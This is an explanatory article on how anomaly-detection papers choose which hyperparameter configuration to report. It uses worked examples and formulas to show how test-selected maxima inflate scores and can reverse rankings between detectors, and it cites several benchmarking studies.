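# Reporting one configuration or a full hyperparameter sweep in anomaly-detection research

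## What is a configuration, and how do papers choose the one they report?

Anomaly detection is the search for data points that do not fit the rest of a dataset, such as an intrusion in network traffic, a fraudulent payment, an implausible entry in a medical register, or a scratched part on a production line. An anomaly detector (some papers write "outlier detector") gives each point a score, with higher scores for more unusual points. The user then checks the points from the highest score down, or sets a threshold and raises an alarm for every point above it. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that anomalies are rare in all these applications, but that what counts as an anomaly differs between them.

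Detectors usually learn without labelled examples of anomalies, because anomalies such as fraud are rare and new kinds can't be collected before they appear. Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection*, call training data "clean" if they contain only normal points and "polluted" if they are unlabelled and include a few anomalies. Papers often use "unsupervised" for both. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, a study of visual inspection in factories, find that word misleading for clean training and prefer "one-class", because a collection of only good parts already contains label information.

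To test a detector, researchers need a benchmark, which is a dataset whose anomalies are already known. Many benchmarks are repurposed classification datasets. Ding and colleagues, for example, took images of handwritten digits, treated the fours as normal, and kept only some of the images of the other nine digits as anomalies. The detector scores every point without access to the labels, and the researcher then compares the scores with the labels.

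### From a ranking to a number

Papers usually measure performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal point, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends more on the top of the list. Going down the ranking, precision is the share of points so far that really are anomalies, and recall is the share of all anomalies found so far. A common way to compute the area is to note the precision at each anomaly and average those values. Take ten points, two anomalies (A) and eight normal points (N), sorted from the highest score to the lowest:

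| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| A N N A N N N N N N | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| N A A N N N N N N N | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| The first ranking, with ten normal points in place of each one | 0.875 | 0.55 |

Two anomalies and eight normal points make sixteen pairs. In the top row, the first anomaly ranks above all eight normal points and the second ranks above six, so AUROC is 14/16. Precision is 1/1 at the first anomaly and 2/4 at the second, so AUPRC is their average, 0.75. The middle row also has 14 pairs in the right order, but a normal point is ranked first, which lowers AUPRC. In the bottom row, AUROC is unchanged, while AUPRC falls because twenty normal points now rank between the two anomalies. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.2 with ten points and about 0.02 in the bottom row, so AUPRC values from datasets with different shares of anomalies are not comparable.

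Röchner and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are a serious problem and AUROC where the main risk is missing an anomaly. "The best settings" always means best by some metric, so the choice of metric can change which settings are best.

### What goes into a configuration

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone must choose before or outside training. A configuration is one choice of values for all of a detector's hyperparameters.

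The most important hyperparameter of local outlier factor (LOF), a detector from 2000, is k, the number of neighbours. LOF estimates how densely the data lie around a point from the distances to its k nearest neighbours, and compares this with the density around those neighbours. A point in a much sparser spot than its neighbours gets a high score. Suppose eight fraudulent payments form a tight clump far away from everything else. With k = 5, the five nearest neighbours of each payment are all in the clump, so the densities match and all eight get ordinary scores. If the same algorithm is run on the same data with k = 20, each neighbourhood must include normal payments, and all eight scores rise sharply.

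Isolation forest, from 2008, builds many trees, each from a random sample of the data. Each tree repeatedly splits its sample on a random feature at a random value until points stand alone. An unusual point tends to stand alone after only a few splits, so the score is based on the number of splits, averaged over the trees. The two main settings are the number of trees, usually 100, and the sample size for each tree, usually 256.

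Ding and colleagues count one or two hyperparameters for older detectors like these and typically four to eight for deep detectors, which are built on neural networks. Some set the shape of the network, such as its depth and width. Some, such as dropout and weight decay, keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Others, such as the learning rate, control the training. Most deep detectors also have a few settings of their own. The simplest deep detector in the study is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each point through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it. The error in rebuilding a point is its anomaly score. The autoencoder has four hyperparameters: the number of layers, the rate at which the layers narrow, the learning rate and the number of training iterations. DeepSVDD has eight. It trains a network to place normal points close to a centre and scores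 each point by its distance from that centre.

The number of possible configurations is the product of the number of candidate values for each setting. For DeepSVDD, Ding and colleagues used three values for each of three settings and two for each of five others, and ran all 3³ × 2⁵ = 864 configurations. Running many configurations, whether from a grid or drawn at random, is called a sweep. Older detectors can have big grids too. *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*, a 2021 study by Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues, used a grid of 1,200 configurations for isolation forest, combining twelve numbers of trees, ten sample sizes and ten shares of the features.

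The point at which training stops is also part of the configuration. A neural network trains in epochs, each one a pass through the training data, and its anomaly scores change from epoch to epoch. An autoencoder that stops too early reconstructs everything badly, and one that trains for too long may learn to reconstruct the anomalies as well. Each saved state of the network, called a checkpoint, is therefore a separate detector that a researcher could choose. In that sense the stopping epoch is a hyperparameter like the learning rate, except that trying other values takes little extra computation, because a single run yields them all. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, treat the choice of checkpoint as part of model selection, because a researcher who has no labelled anomalies for choosing the learning rate has none for choosing the checkpoint either. *Quantitative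 Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) describes the choice of epoch as important and often overlooked. The options it gives include the last epoch, the epoch with the lowest loss, and the epoch with the best AUROC on a validation set of normal and abnormal samples.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. It usually isn't part of the configuration, because a seed that did well on one dataset gives no reason to expect the same on the next. It still affects the score, and it can control more than the initial weights. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), the seed also determines which points go into training, validation and test.

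### Four selection rules

Suppose a user has 864 configurations to choose from. In ordinary supervised learning, she would set aside some labelled data, test the configurations on it, and keep the best. A user who turned to anomaly detection because she has no labelled anomalies cannot do this. She can run all 864 and get 864 rankings of her data, but she has no labels to evaluate them against. A researcher running a benchmark study does have the labels, and so can evaluate every configuration.

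A selection rule determines which configuration's score a paper reports. Soenen and colleagues described four. Let A be a detector, θ a configuration, D₁ to D_b the benchmark datasets, and q(A(θ, D_j)) the quality of the detector's output on dataset j, measured for instance by AUROC.

The default rule takes a configuration θ̄ from the original paper or a software library and averages the result over the datasets:

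$$Q_{\text{default}}(A)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} q\big(A(\bar\theta_j, D_j)\big)$$

The index j is needed because some defaults are rules of thumb whose values depend on the dataset. For LOF, Soenen and colleagues used k = max(10, 0.03·|D|), which is 3% of the points but at least 10. This gives 10 neighbours for a dataset of 148 points and 1,486 for one of 49,534.

The same authors list several problems with using defaults, even though this formula seems fair because it uses no test labels. Different papers and libraries use different defaults, and often nobody knows where they came from. If someone chose a default because it did well on popular datasets that are now in the benchmark, the old detector has an advantage. A new detector has no default, so its inventors must choose one in some other way, which makes the comparison uneven. Defaults also assume that users don't tune, which understates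 how well detectors that depend heavily on their settings can perform.

The test-selected rule picks the best configuration separately on each dataset, using the labels that also produce the score:

$$\theta^*_j=\arg\max_\theta\, q\big(A(\theta, D_j)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{test}}(A)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} q\big(A(\theta^*_j, D_j)\big)$$

Soenen and colleagues call the result peak performance (others call it "oracle") and acknowledge that it measures a detector's potential. Using it to estimate what a user will get assumes that the user always guesses the best configuration.

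Another option is to look for the one configuration that does best on average over the whole collection:

$$\tilde\theta=\arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} q\big(A(\theta, D_j)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{single}}(A)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} q\big(A(\tilde\theta, D_j)\big)$$

This approach treats old and new detectors alike and avoids arguments over whose default is right, but it still uses the test labels. Soenen and colleagues included it as a reference point and noted that few papers use it.

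The validation-selected rule, which they recommend, splits each dataset. A small labelled part D^L chooses the configuration, and the remainder produces the score:

$$\theta^\dagger_j=\arg\max_\theta\, q_{D^L_j}\big(A(\theta, D_j)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{val}}(A)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} q_{D_j\setminus D^L_j}\big(A(\theta^\dagger_j, D_j)\big)$$

Using a labelled part of the data conflicts with the assumption that there are no labels. Soenen and colleagues respond that, in their experience, a practitioner who wants a better detector will usually agree to label a few points. They find this much more realistic than assuming that the practitioner is content with the defaults or guesses the optimum.

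An invented example shows how far apart the four can lie. A detector has one hyperparameter, k, with 20 as its default, and the benchmark consists of two datasets:

| k | AUROC on payments | AUROC on sensors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The default rule gives an AUROC of 0.74. The best single configuration, k = 50, gives 0.77. Test selection, which uses k = 5 for the payments and k = 50 for the sensors, gives 0.87. Now suppose we select k with a small labelled set and get k = 5 for the payments, which is the best choice, and k = 20 for the sensors, which is not. If the AUROCs on the remaining points match the table, this validation-selected score is 0.80. All four numbers describe the same detector on the same data, and a paper could report any of them as "AUROC".

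Part of this ordering follows from arithmetic. Test selection takes the maximum on every dataset, so no rule that picks from the same grid can beat it on the same evaluation points. The best single configuration cannot score below a fixed default if that default is in the grid. The LOF grid of Soenen and colleagues, for example, did not include the rule-of-thumb value of k = 1,486, because it ended far lower, at k = 299. Validation selection can score below the default even when the grid includes it, if the few labelled points are unrepresentative.

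*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) compares the results from the best configuration for each dataset with those from one configuration for all datasets, and treats a large difference as a sign that the detector is sensitive to its settings.

The rules for choosing the stopping epoch look much the same. Hossain and colleagues write m_t for a test metric after epoch t and a_t for the validation AUROC. The test-selected score is max_t m_t, and the validation-selected score is m_{t*}, where t* is the epoch with the highest a_t. They trained every detector in their main comparison for 400 epochs, so the test-selected score can be the best of hundreds of candidates from one run. They also note that the maximum is taken separately for each metric. A paper that follows this rule may therefore report an AUROC from epoch 60 next to an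 AUPRC from epoch 310, even though no single trained network achieved both.

### What authors have done in practice

Soenen and colleagues supported their 2021 argument with a literature review, which cites 27 papers that used default configurations and 11 that reported test-selected scores. Two papers are on both lists, so about three in ten of the 36 papers used test selection. This share is rough because the papers were not chosen at random and, as Soenen and colleagues note, a paper on either list may also have used other rules. They also found that comparisons of anomaly detectors largely overlooked validation selection, which is standard in the rest of machine learning.

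A year later, Ding and colleagues looked at deep detectors, which have more settings to choose. They cite six papers that fixed the hyperparameters and presented the values as defaults or recommendations, three that tuned some of them on held-out labelled data, and three that chose critical ones using the test data. The last three cover DeepSVDD, GANomaly (a detector that trains two networks against each other) and a robust autoencoder called RDA. None of the surveyed papers tried to select a configuration without labels.

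The six papers with recommended values are harder to judge than the three that tuned on test data, because readers usually cannot find out how the recommended values were chosen. If the authors tried a dozen configurations on the benchmark and recommended the best one, the "default" was also selected on test data. Recommendations can also vary by dataset. DeepSVDD's inventors recommended two convolutional modules for images of handwritten digits and three larger ones for small colour photographs, so a user with X-ray images has to guess. Later papers often copied an earlier detector's settings to make the comparison fair, but Ding and colleagues doubt that the same values suit two different methods equally well.

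More recent reviews suggest that the habit has lasted. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and van Leeuwen, 2025) reviewed ten detectors that look for unusual nodes in a network, such as fake accounts among real ones. It reports that eight of the ten were published with at least one hyperparameter set using labels. The paper calls this "label leakage", meaning that tuning drew on information that should have been unavailable. ANEMONE, for instance, has a weight that balances two parts of its training objective, and the weight was set to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 on three citation networks. GRADATE has a pair of such weights, set separately for each of six datasets, from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.7). The exceptions are CONAD and CoLA. The CoLA paper found that the best value of its main setting depended on the dataset, but used 4 for all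 of them. All ten detectors are self-supervised methods for graphs, so the proportion may differ for other kinds of detector.

Baitieva and colleagues reviewed publications on visual inspection and found that using the test score to decide when to stop training, or reporting the best epoch, is widespread, though they give no count. In open-set graph detection, training uses a few labelled anomalies of one kind, and the detector must also find other kinds. Hossain and colleagues describe reporting the best test epoch as the typical convention there, though it is rarely stated. Lu and Yan audited released code for detectors of unusual whole graphs, such as molecules. Of the 14 code bases they examined besides their main benchmark, 8 used test labels to select checkpoints or hyperparameters.

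Some papers on time-series detection follow better tuning practices, helped by the TSB-AD benchmark, which includes a separate split for tuning. *PaAno* (2026) compares a new detector with 46 others and tunes the baselines on that split in the same way as its own method. *LEAP* (2026) makes all architecture and hyperparameter choices on 20 multivariate and 48 univariate tuning series, or on internal validation data, and keeps the evaluation series for the final results. This differs slightly from the approach of Soenen and colleagues, in which the labelled points come from the dataset the detector will face. Because the tuning points here come from other series, the chosen configuration has to carry over to data it was not tuned for.

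When a benchmark has no tuning split, authors make their own. *Consistency-guided semi-supervised outlier detection in heterogeneous data using fuzzy rough sets* (2025) tunes its unsupervised baselines on a validation set with a handful of labelled outliers, for example five, and treats all unlabelled points as normal. This is fairer than comparing untuned baselines with a method that trains on labelled outliers. But it is a weak basis for choosing a configuration, because five anomalies are few and some of the points treated as normal may be anomalies.

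*UniOD* (2025) tuned the competing detectors on earlier labelled datasets and applied those settings to the new dataset without using any of its labels. LOF and several others did better than with their defaults, while some did slightly worse. The paper offers two explanations: the defaults were already reasonable for most cases, and the earlier datasets could differ a good deal from the new one.

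## Why does the best of many configurations look better than it is?

In the example with payments and sensors, test selection gave an AUROC of 0.87 and the default gave 0.74. A gap like this can have two causes. The selected configuration may suit the data better, in which case the detector can perform that well, but a user without labels couldn't have found the right setting. Or the configuration may have been lucky because it happened to rank a few anomalies in this test set highly.

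Testing the configurations on new labelled points from the same source would show whether the best one is really better, in which case it would keep its lead, or was lucky and falls back towards the rest. Lu and Yan did a similar check on their graph detectors by choosing a checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measuring it on the other half. About half of the gain from test selection disappeared. A larger test set also reduces luck, but a user without labels still can't find the better setting.

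### Why the maximum of noisy scores is too high

Suppose a researcher tests n configurations. Let t_i be the true AUROC of configuration i, meaning the value it would reach on an unlimited supply of test points from the same source. Let s_i be its AUROC on the actual test set, and e_i the difference:

$$s_i=t_i+e_i,\qquad E[e_i]=0$$

If the researcher fixes one configuration in advance, its score is right on average. The maximum is not. Call the truly best configuration j. The highest score in the sweep can never be lower than the score of j, so

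$$E\big[\max_i s_i\big]\;\ge\;E[s_j]=t_j=\max_i t_i$$

The left side is strictly larger if some other configuration has a chance of scoring higher than j by luck. So on average the reported score exceeds even the true AUROC of the best configuration in the grid, and the configuration with the highest score may not be the best one.

The size of the excess is easiest to see when all n configurations are equally good, with true AUROC t, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then

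$$E\big[\max_i s_i\big]=t+\sigma c_n$$

where c_n is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty, 2.25 for fifty and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few extra configurations add the most, but the expected maximum never stops rising.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated data. For each simulation they generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data, trains on the rest and counts the errors on the part left out. For each dataset they kept the settings with the lowest error.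 This error averaged 37.8% for one classifier and 41.7% for the other, while the error on 20,000 new samples was 50% for both.

They also argue that the bias is general. If K settings have the same true error, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance that at least one falls below is 1 − (1/2)^K, or 97% for five settings. Their remedy is to treat tuning as part of training. They left out one sample, tuned and trained on the other 39, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for all 40. This "nested" cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2% for the classifier that had shown 37.8%. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because each training set is one sample short.

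The search can also make the chosen configuration worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error stopped falling after 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted quirks of the sample.

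Differences between configurations can easily be smaller than the noise. Hossain and colleagues examined a rule that treats two configurations as tied if their AUROCs are within 0.002 of each other. On all six graphs they checked, this margin was smaller than the standard error of the difference, even with ten seeds. A researcher who uses such a rule will often pick a configuration that would not come out best with another set of seeds.

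### Twenty detectors that guess

Take a test set with 20 anomalies and 380 normal points, and a detector that assigns scores at random. Its expected AUROC is 0.5. Soenen and colleagues give the variance around that value, which they use to work out how many labelled points a validation set needs before it can tell a detector from a guess. With m₁ anomalies and m₀ normal points, the standard deviation is

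$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{m_0+m_1+1}{12\,m_0\,m_1}}=\sqrt{\frac{401}{12\cdot 380\cdot 20}}\approx 0.066$$

and the distribution is roughly normal. Now run 20 such detectors independently and report the best one. Its expected AUROC is 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.066, or about 0.62. On the next test set, the same detector is back to an expected 0.5.

| Anomalies | Normal points | Standard deviation of a random detector | Expected best of 20 |
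|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.133 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 380 | 0.066 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 0.021 | 0.54 |

The number of anomalies matters much more than the size of the test set. With 20 anomalies and 100,000 normal points, the standard deviation is still 0.065. Lu and Yan cite earlier studies from other areas of machine learning in which years of repeated use of large public test sets caused little overfitting, but those test sets usually have many examples of every class. An anomaly-detection test set can be huge and still contain only a handful of anomalies.

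Averaging over a benchmark reduces the inflation only under some selection rules. Suppose a benchmark has 16 datasets of the size in the middle row. If a researcher picks whichever of the 20 random detectors has the highest mean AUROC across the benchmark, the expected value of that mean is about 0.53, because each detector's good and bad luck on different datasets partly cancel out before she chooses. If she picks the best detector separately for each dataset, the expected mean is 0.62 however many datasets there are.

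Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, produced 41 sets of scores for each of 250 real time series in the UCR Anomaly Archive, without using any information about where the anomaly was. The best of N attempts counted as a success if its AUROC was at least 90% of that of the best of six real detectors. One attempt succeeded on 4% of the series, the best of ten on 25%, and the best of 41 on 60%.

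The median AUROC of the best attempt was 0.90, much higher than the formula above would give. A typical anomaly in this archive is a run of 101 points, and if every point had an independent random score, the best of 41 attempts should reach only about 0.56. But some of Lyu's attempts were random walks, which drift slowly up and down, so all 101 points tend to score high together or low together, and the whole anomaly behaves almost like a single point.

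AUPRC was much harder to inflate, with corresponding success rates of 2%, 5% and 8%. A random ranking has an AUPRC close to the share of anomalies, which is typically 0.34% in this archive, so the best of 41 random rankings usually still has a tiny AUPRC. The protection is weaker where anomalies are more common. On NAB, another collection of series, the best of 41 guesses succeeded on a quarter of the series when scored with a variant of AUPRC adapted to time series. The protection also applies only to guesses, because a detector with some skill has an AUPRC well above the random level, and that AUPRC can vary widely between configurations.

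### Why similar configurations gain less

Real configurations are not independent guesses. LOF with k = 20 and LOF with k = 21 rank almost all points the same way, and if the test set happens to contain a few easy anomalies, both scores go up. Suppose the errors of any two configurations have correlation ρ. Each error then has a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all the scores together, so it cannot help one configuration beat another, and it averages out to zero. Only the private part raises the maximum:

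$$E\big[\max_i s_i\big]=t+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;c_n$$

With ρ = 0.75 the excess is half as large, so for σ = 0.066 the best of 20 would come out about 0.06 above the true value instead of 0.12. A sweep over 149 values of k, or over 400 successive epochs, therefore contains far fewer than 149 or 400 independent chances. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the activity of chemicals from their structure, makes the related point that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

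A published maximum is hard to correct afterwards, because even a reader who knows that the authors tried 200 configurations would also need to know how similar those configurations were.

### How the maximum can reverse a ranking

Now let the configurations of a detector differ in their results, for whatever reason. Detector A's AUROC varies over its configurations with mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.02. Detector B has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.06. Both distributions are normal. A randomly chosen configuration of A beats a randomly chosen configuration of B nearly four times out of five. The expected best score depends on the number of configurations tried:

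| Configurations tried | c_n | A: 0.85 + 0.02c_n | B: 0.80 + 0.06c_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.895 | 0.935 |

B overtakes A once 0.04c_n exceeds 0.05, which happens at six configurations, and it leads by 0.04 at fifty. The first row applies to a user who has no labels to tune with, and for her A is better by 0.05. Reporting the maximum favors detectors that are sensitive to their settings, which is a defect for her, and it also favors whoever tries the most configurations.

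How much of B's rise would remain on new data depends on what causes the spread in its scores. If the true AUROCs vary with variance τ² and luck on the test set adds variance σ², then the expected real share of the winner's lead over the mean is τ²/(τ² + σ²). If this share is three quarters for B, the best of fifty configurations scores 0.935 on the test set and about 0.90 on new points. B's potential is then largely real, and B is worth considering for someone with enough labels.

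The normal curve probably overstates B's best score. AUROC cannot exceed 1, and a detector's large spread may come from a tail of failed configurations below a cluster of decent ones. The maximum of such a distribution rises less than the standard deviation suggests.

Cawley and Talbot made one classifier look better than two others by changing only how it was tuned. They compared the three on 13 benchmark datasets, each with 20 or 100 predefined splits into training and test data. When they tuned every classifier afresh on each split, the average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, which gave no evidence of a difference. They then rescored the first classifier using a shortcut that was common at the time. They tuned it on only the first five splits and used the median settings on every split. Those settings were chosen using some points that later appear in test sets, and a median varies less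 than any single choice. The first classifier's average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and the difference was statistically significant.

Using the shortcut for all three did not make the comparison fair again, because on five of the 13 datasets it helped that classifier significantly more than it helped one of its rivals. When the tuning procedure was deliberately made less reliable in a further experiment, the shortcut hid the resulting loss of performance. As with B, a biased procedure can favour one method over another even if everyone uses it.

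### A tuned method against untuned ones

Both detectors in the table had the same number of configurations, but in published comparisons the numbers often differ. Suppose a new detector and an old one are equally good, both with B's mean and spread. The inventors try 20 configurations of the new one and report the best, but run the old one with a default of average quality. The expected result is 0.91 against 0.80, a difference that many researchers would present as a clear advance. Inventors who adjust a method over months of development can easily run more than 20 trials without counting them.

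Such tuning can be invisible in the final experiment. Cawley and Talbot examined a practice in which researchers choose the settings in a preliminary study on all the data, then keep them fixed during an otherwise proper cross-validation. Although the classifier had only two hyperparameters, its measured error was lower on all 13 datasets than when the tuning excluded the test data, significantly so on 11. On one dataset it fell from 4.28% to 3.74%. A recommended configuration for a new anomaly detector may have been chosen in the same way.

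A researcher who sweeps every detector may still try far more configurations of one than of another. In the grids of Soenen and colleagues, a histogram-based detector had 20 configurations and a cluster-based one had 4,320. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4,320 would lie almost twice as many standard deviations above the mean as the best of 20. Many of the 4,320 configurations are similar, so the real advantage is smaller, but its size can't be determined from the grid alone. Giving each detector the same number of trials removes this problem, though B would still win with fifty trials each.

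Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper makes the inequality harder to see. Hossain and colleagues point out that copied scores come with different splits, tuning budgets and numbers of seeds, which rules out a paired comparison, where both methods use the same split and seed in each run. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues, 2022) shows how much reported scores can differ. On a thyroid dataset, the inventors of a detector called DSEBM had reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a chosen threshold, of 0.84. A later paper reported 0.15 or less, and Alvarez and colleagues got 0.24. Two other papers had copied their DSEBM results from the paper that reported 0.15 or less.

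Alvarez and colleagues also found that older baselines with optimised hyperparameters did better than the literature had reported, and beat most of the deep detectors on two medical datasets. Tuning alone cannot explain the improvement, because the study also standardised the data splits and thresholds. The comparison may also have favoured the baselines, since all the deep detectors were trained with the same learning rate.

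### What the final settings leave out

Many authors publish their final configuration, which, with the code and seed, is often enough for others to get the same number on the same data. But readers care about a broader result, that the detector does well when someone sets it up the way the authors did. Nobody can repeat that setup process if the authors don't describe their search.

A paper might report a score of 0.935 and list eight hyperparameter values. The detector could reach that score with almost any sensible settings, or the score could be the best of fifty configurations of a detector that does worse with most settings. Rerunning the listed values gives 0.935 in both cases, so readers can distinguish them only if the paper reports the full search. Without it, a researcher doesn't know how much tuning a rival method needs for a fair comparison.

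Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call the missing record a log. It contains every choice and measurement from a search, including the code, seed, range of values searched, results and running time. With such a log, a reader can at least see how many configurations were tried and how they scored.

### The case for reporting the best score

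The argument for reporting test-selected scores is that it can be useful to know how well a detector could perform. If a detector does badly even with the best of 864 configurations, chosen using the test labels, another way of selecting from the same grid is unlikely to make it perform well. A very good score gives researchers a reason to look for ways to find good settings without labels.

Some benchmarks label such scores openly. Lu and Yan cite DomainBed, a benchmark for models that must work on data from new sources. It treats the selection rule as part of the method and reports results selected on the test data separately, as an "oracle". The paper on UB-GOLD, the graph benchmark that Lu and Yan re-examined, states that hyperparameters were tuned by test AUROC and calls the results upper bounds. But it doesn't mention that the code also keeps the checkpoint with the best test AUROC.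 Lu and Yan recommend clearly marking all such results as diagnostic upper bounds.

A score labelled an "upper bound" is a ceiling only for this grid and this test set. A finer grid might contain a better configuration, and the same configuration will tend to do worse on new data because part of its score was luck. The label is also less useful for comparing methods than for interpreting a single score. Cawley and Talbot argue that studies with a biased procedure are not even internally consistent, because the bias differs between methods. If A and B both carry the label, a reader knows that their scores of 0.895 and 0.935 are optimistic, but not that A would do better than B without tuning.

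### How the choice of search space can decide a comparison

Cooper and colleagues argue that the choice of which range of values to search can by itself determine which method wins, a problem they call "hyperparameter deception". They trained the same image-classification network with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They first repeated a well-known experiment that tuned the learning rate for every optimiser but left the other settings of one optimiser, Adam, at their defaults. Adam did worse than the simpler optimisers. When they also tuned a small constant in Adam called ε, the difference essentially vanished.

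The confidence intervals in the first experiment did not reveal that another reasonable search might give a different winner. A significance test only assesses whether the same search would give the same winner again.

To make this precise, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can run any searches it likes within a time limit t and then shows the reader only the logs it wants. Let p be a claim such as "A is better than B". A way of drawing conclusions is safe if

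$$\neg\big(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p\;\wedge\;\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\big)$$

where ◇_t means that the demon can bring something about within time t, and 𝓑 means that the reader concludes it. In words, the demon must not be able to lead the reader to p if it could also have led her to the opposite. The demon stands for the worst case. Honest researchers can make the same choices by habit or accident.

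Comparing A and B by their best scores fails this test. With one configuration each, A leads by 0.05 on average, and with fifty each, B leads by 0.04. Enough repetitions would make either result statistically significant. Changing the range from which B's configurations come has a similar effect, even if A and B always get the same number of trials:

| Range searched for B | B leads on expected best score from |
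|---|---|
| Original range | 6 configurations |
| Only the better half of the original range | 2 configurations |
| Range widened so that half of all draws score 0.5 | 17 configurations |

The detectors are identical in all three rows. A researcher who knows from earlier experiments where B works well will search the better half. One who is new to B may well search the wide range. With ten configurations each, the first researcher will conclude that B is better, and the second will conclude that A is better.

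Cooper and colleagues also propose a defence, in which the researcher runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every group. For A and B with ten groups of fifty, B wins any one group about 93% of the time, so all ten agree in only about half of the cases. With ten groups of five, they almost never all agree, so the researcher would usually conclude nothing, which seems right for a comparison this dependent on the search. When Cooper and colleagues applied a relaxed version to their optimisers, about 79% of the resampled comparisons contradicted the claim that the simplest one beats Adam. That is enough to reject the claim if the required agreement is 75%, but if it is 80%, the reader can draw no conclusion.

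The guarantee holds only if the allowed search distributions do not differ too much. Searching only the better half of B's range violates this condition, because it gives no chance to values that the original search includes. So the defence protects against a lucky draw from an agreed range, but researchers still have to agree on the range.

The example also suggests a limit to the argument, because the contradictory conclusions about A and B concern different questions. A is better when one configuration is picked at random, and B is better when the best of fifty is picked from B's original range. Both statements are true, and a paper can make either without deceiving anyone if it gives the range and the number of trials. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which restates the case against hyperparameter deception, likewise asks researchers to state explicitly how they chose the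 settings of the search itself.

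## How much do scores vary between configurations of the same detector?

Detectors A and B in the previous section had invented spreads of 0.02 and 0.06. For real detectors, researchers have measured standard deviations from about 0.02 to almost 0.17. The standard deviation depends a good deal on which settings they varied and by how much.

### A sweep of five deep detectors

In 2022, Ding and colleagues made the first large measurement of this variation for deep detectors. They swept the autoencoder, DeepSVDD, GANomaly, RDA and RandNet, which combines 50 or 200 autoencoders into one detector. They usually gave each hyperparameter two or three values, including any that the detector's inventors had recommended, and trained every combination. That made 81 configurations for the autoencoder, 162 for GANomaly, 192 for RandNet, 324 for RDA and 864 for DeepSVDD. They ran each sweep with three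 seeds, used both clean and polluted training data, and trained more than 35,000 models in all.

RandNet was designed for tables rather than images. The other four had to find other digits among handwritten fours, a task known as MNIST-4. These are the AUROCs across each grid:

| Detector | Training data | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | clean | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.931 | 0.029 |
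| RDA | clean | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.889 | 0.024 |
| DeepSVDD | clean | 0.758 | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.020 |
| GANomaly | clean | 0.175 | 0.957 | 0.789 | 0.166 |
| Autoencoder | polluted | 0.763 | 0.912 | 0.857 | 0.030 |
| RDA | polluted | 0.623 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.037 |
| DeepSVDD | polluted | 0.675 | 0.917 | 0.817 | 0.042 |
| GANomaly | polluted | 0.291 | 0.866 | 0.672 | 0.103 |

GANomaly's worst configuration has an AUROC of 0.175, which is worse than random scoring and means that it gives a normal four a higher anomaly score than an anomaly in more than 82% of pairs. The settings were not extreme, since no setting in GANomaly's grid varied by more than a factor of ten and training lasted between 10 and 25 epochs.

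The gap between the lowest and highest scores can also exaggerate how much configurations typically vary. DeepSVDD's clean results span 0.21, but their standard deviation is only 0.020. The worst configuration is more than eight standard deviations below the mean and the best is about two above it, so most of the 864 configurations must perform about equally well while a few fail badly. A larger grid is also more likely to include a failure, so it is unfair to compare DeepSVDD's range with the range for the autoencoder's 81 configurations.

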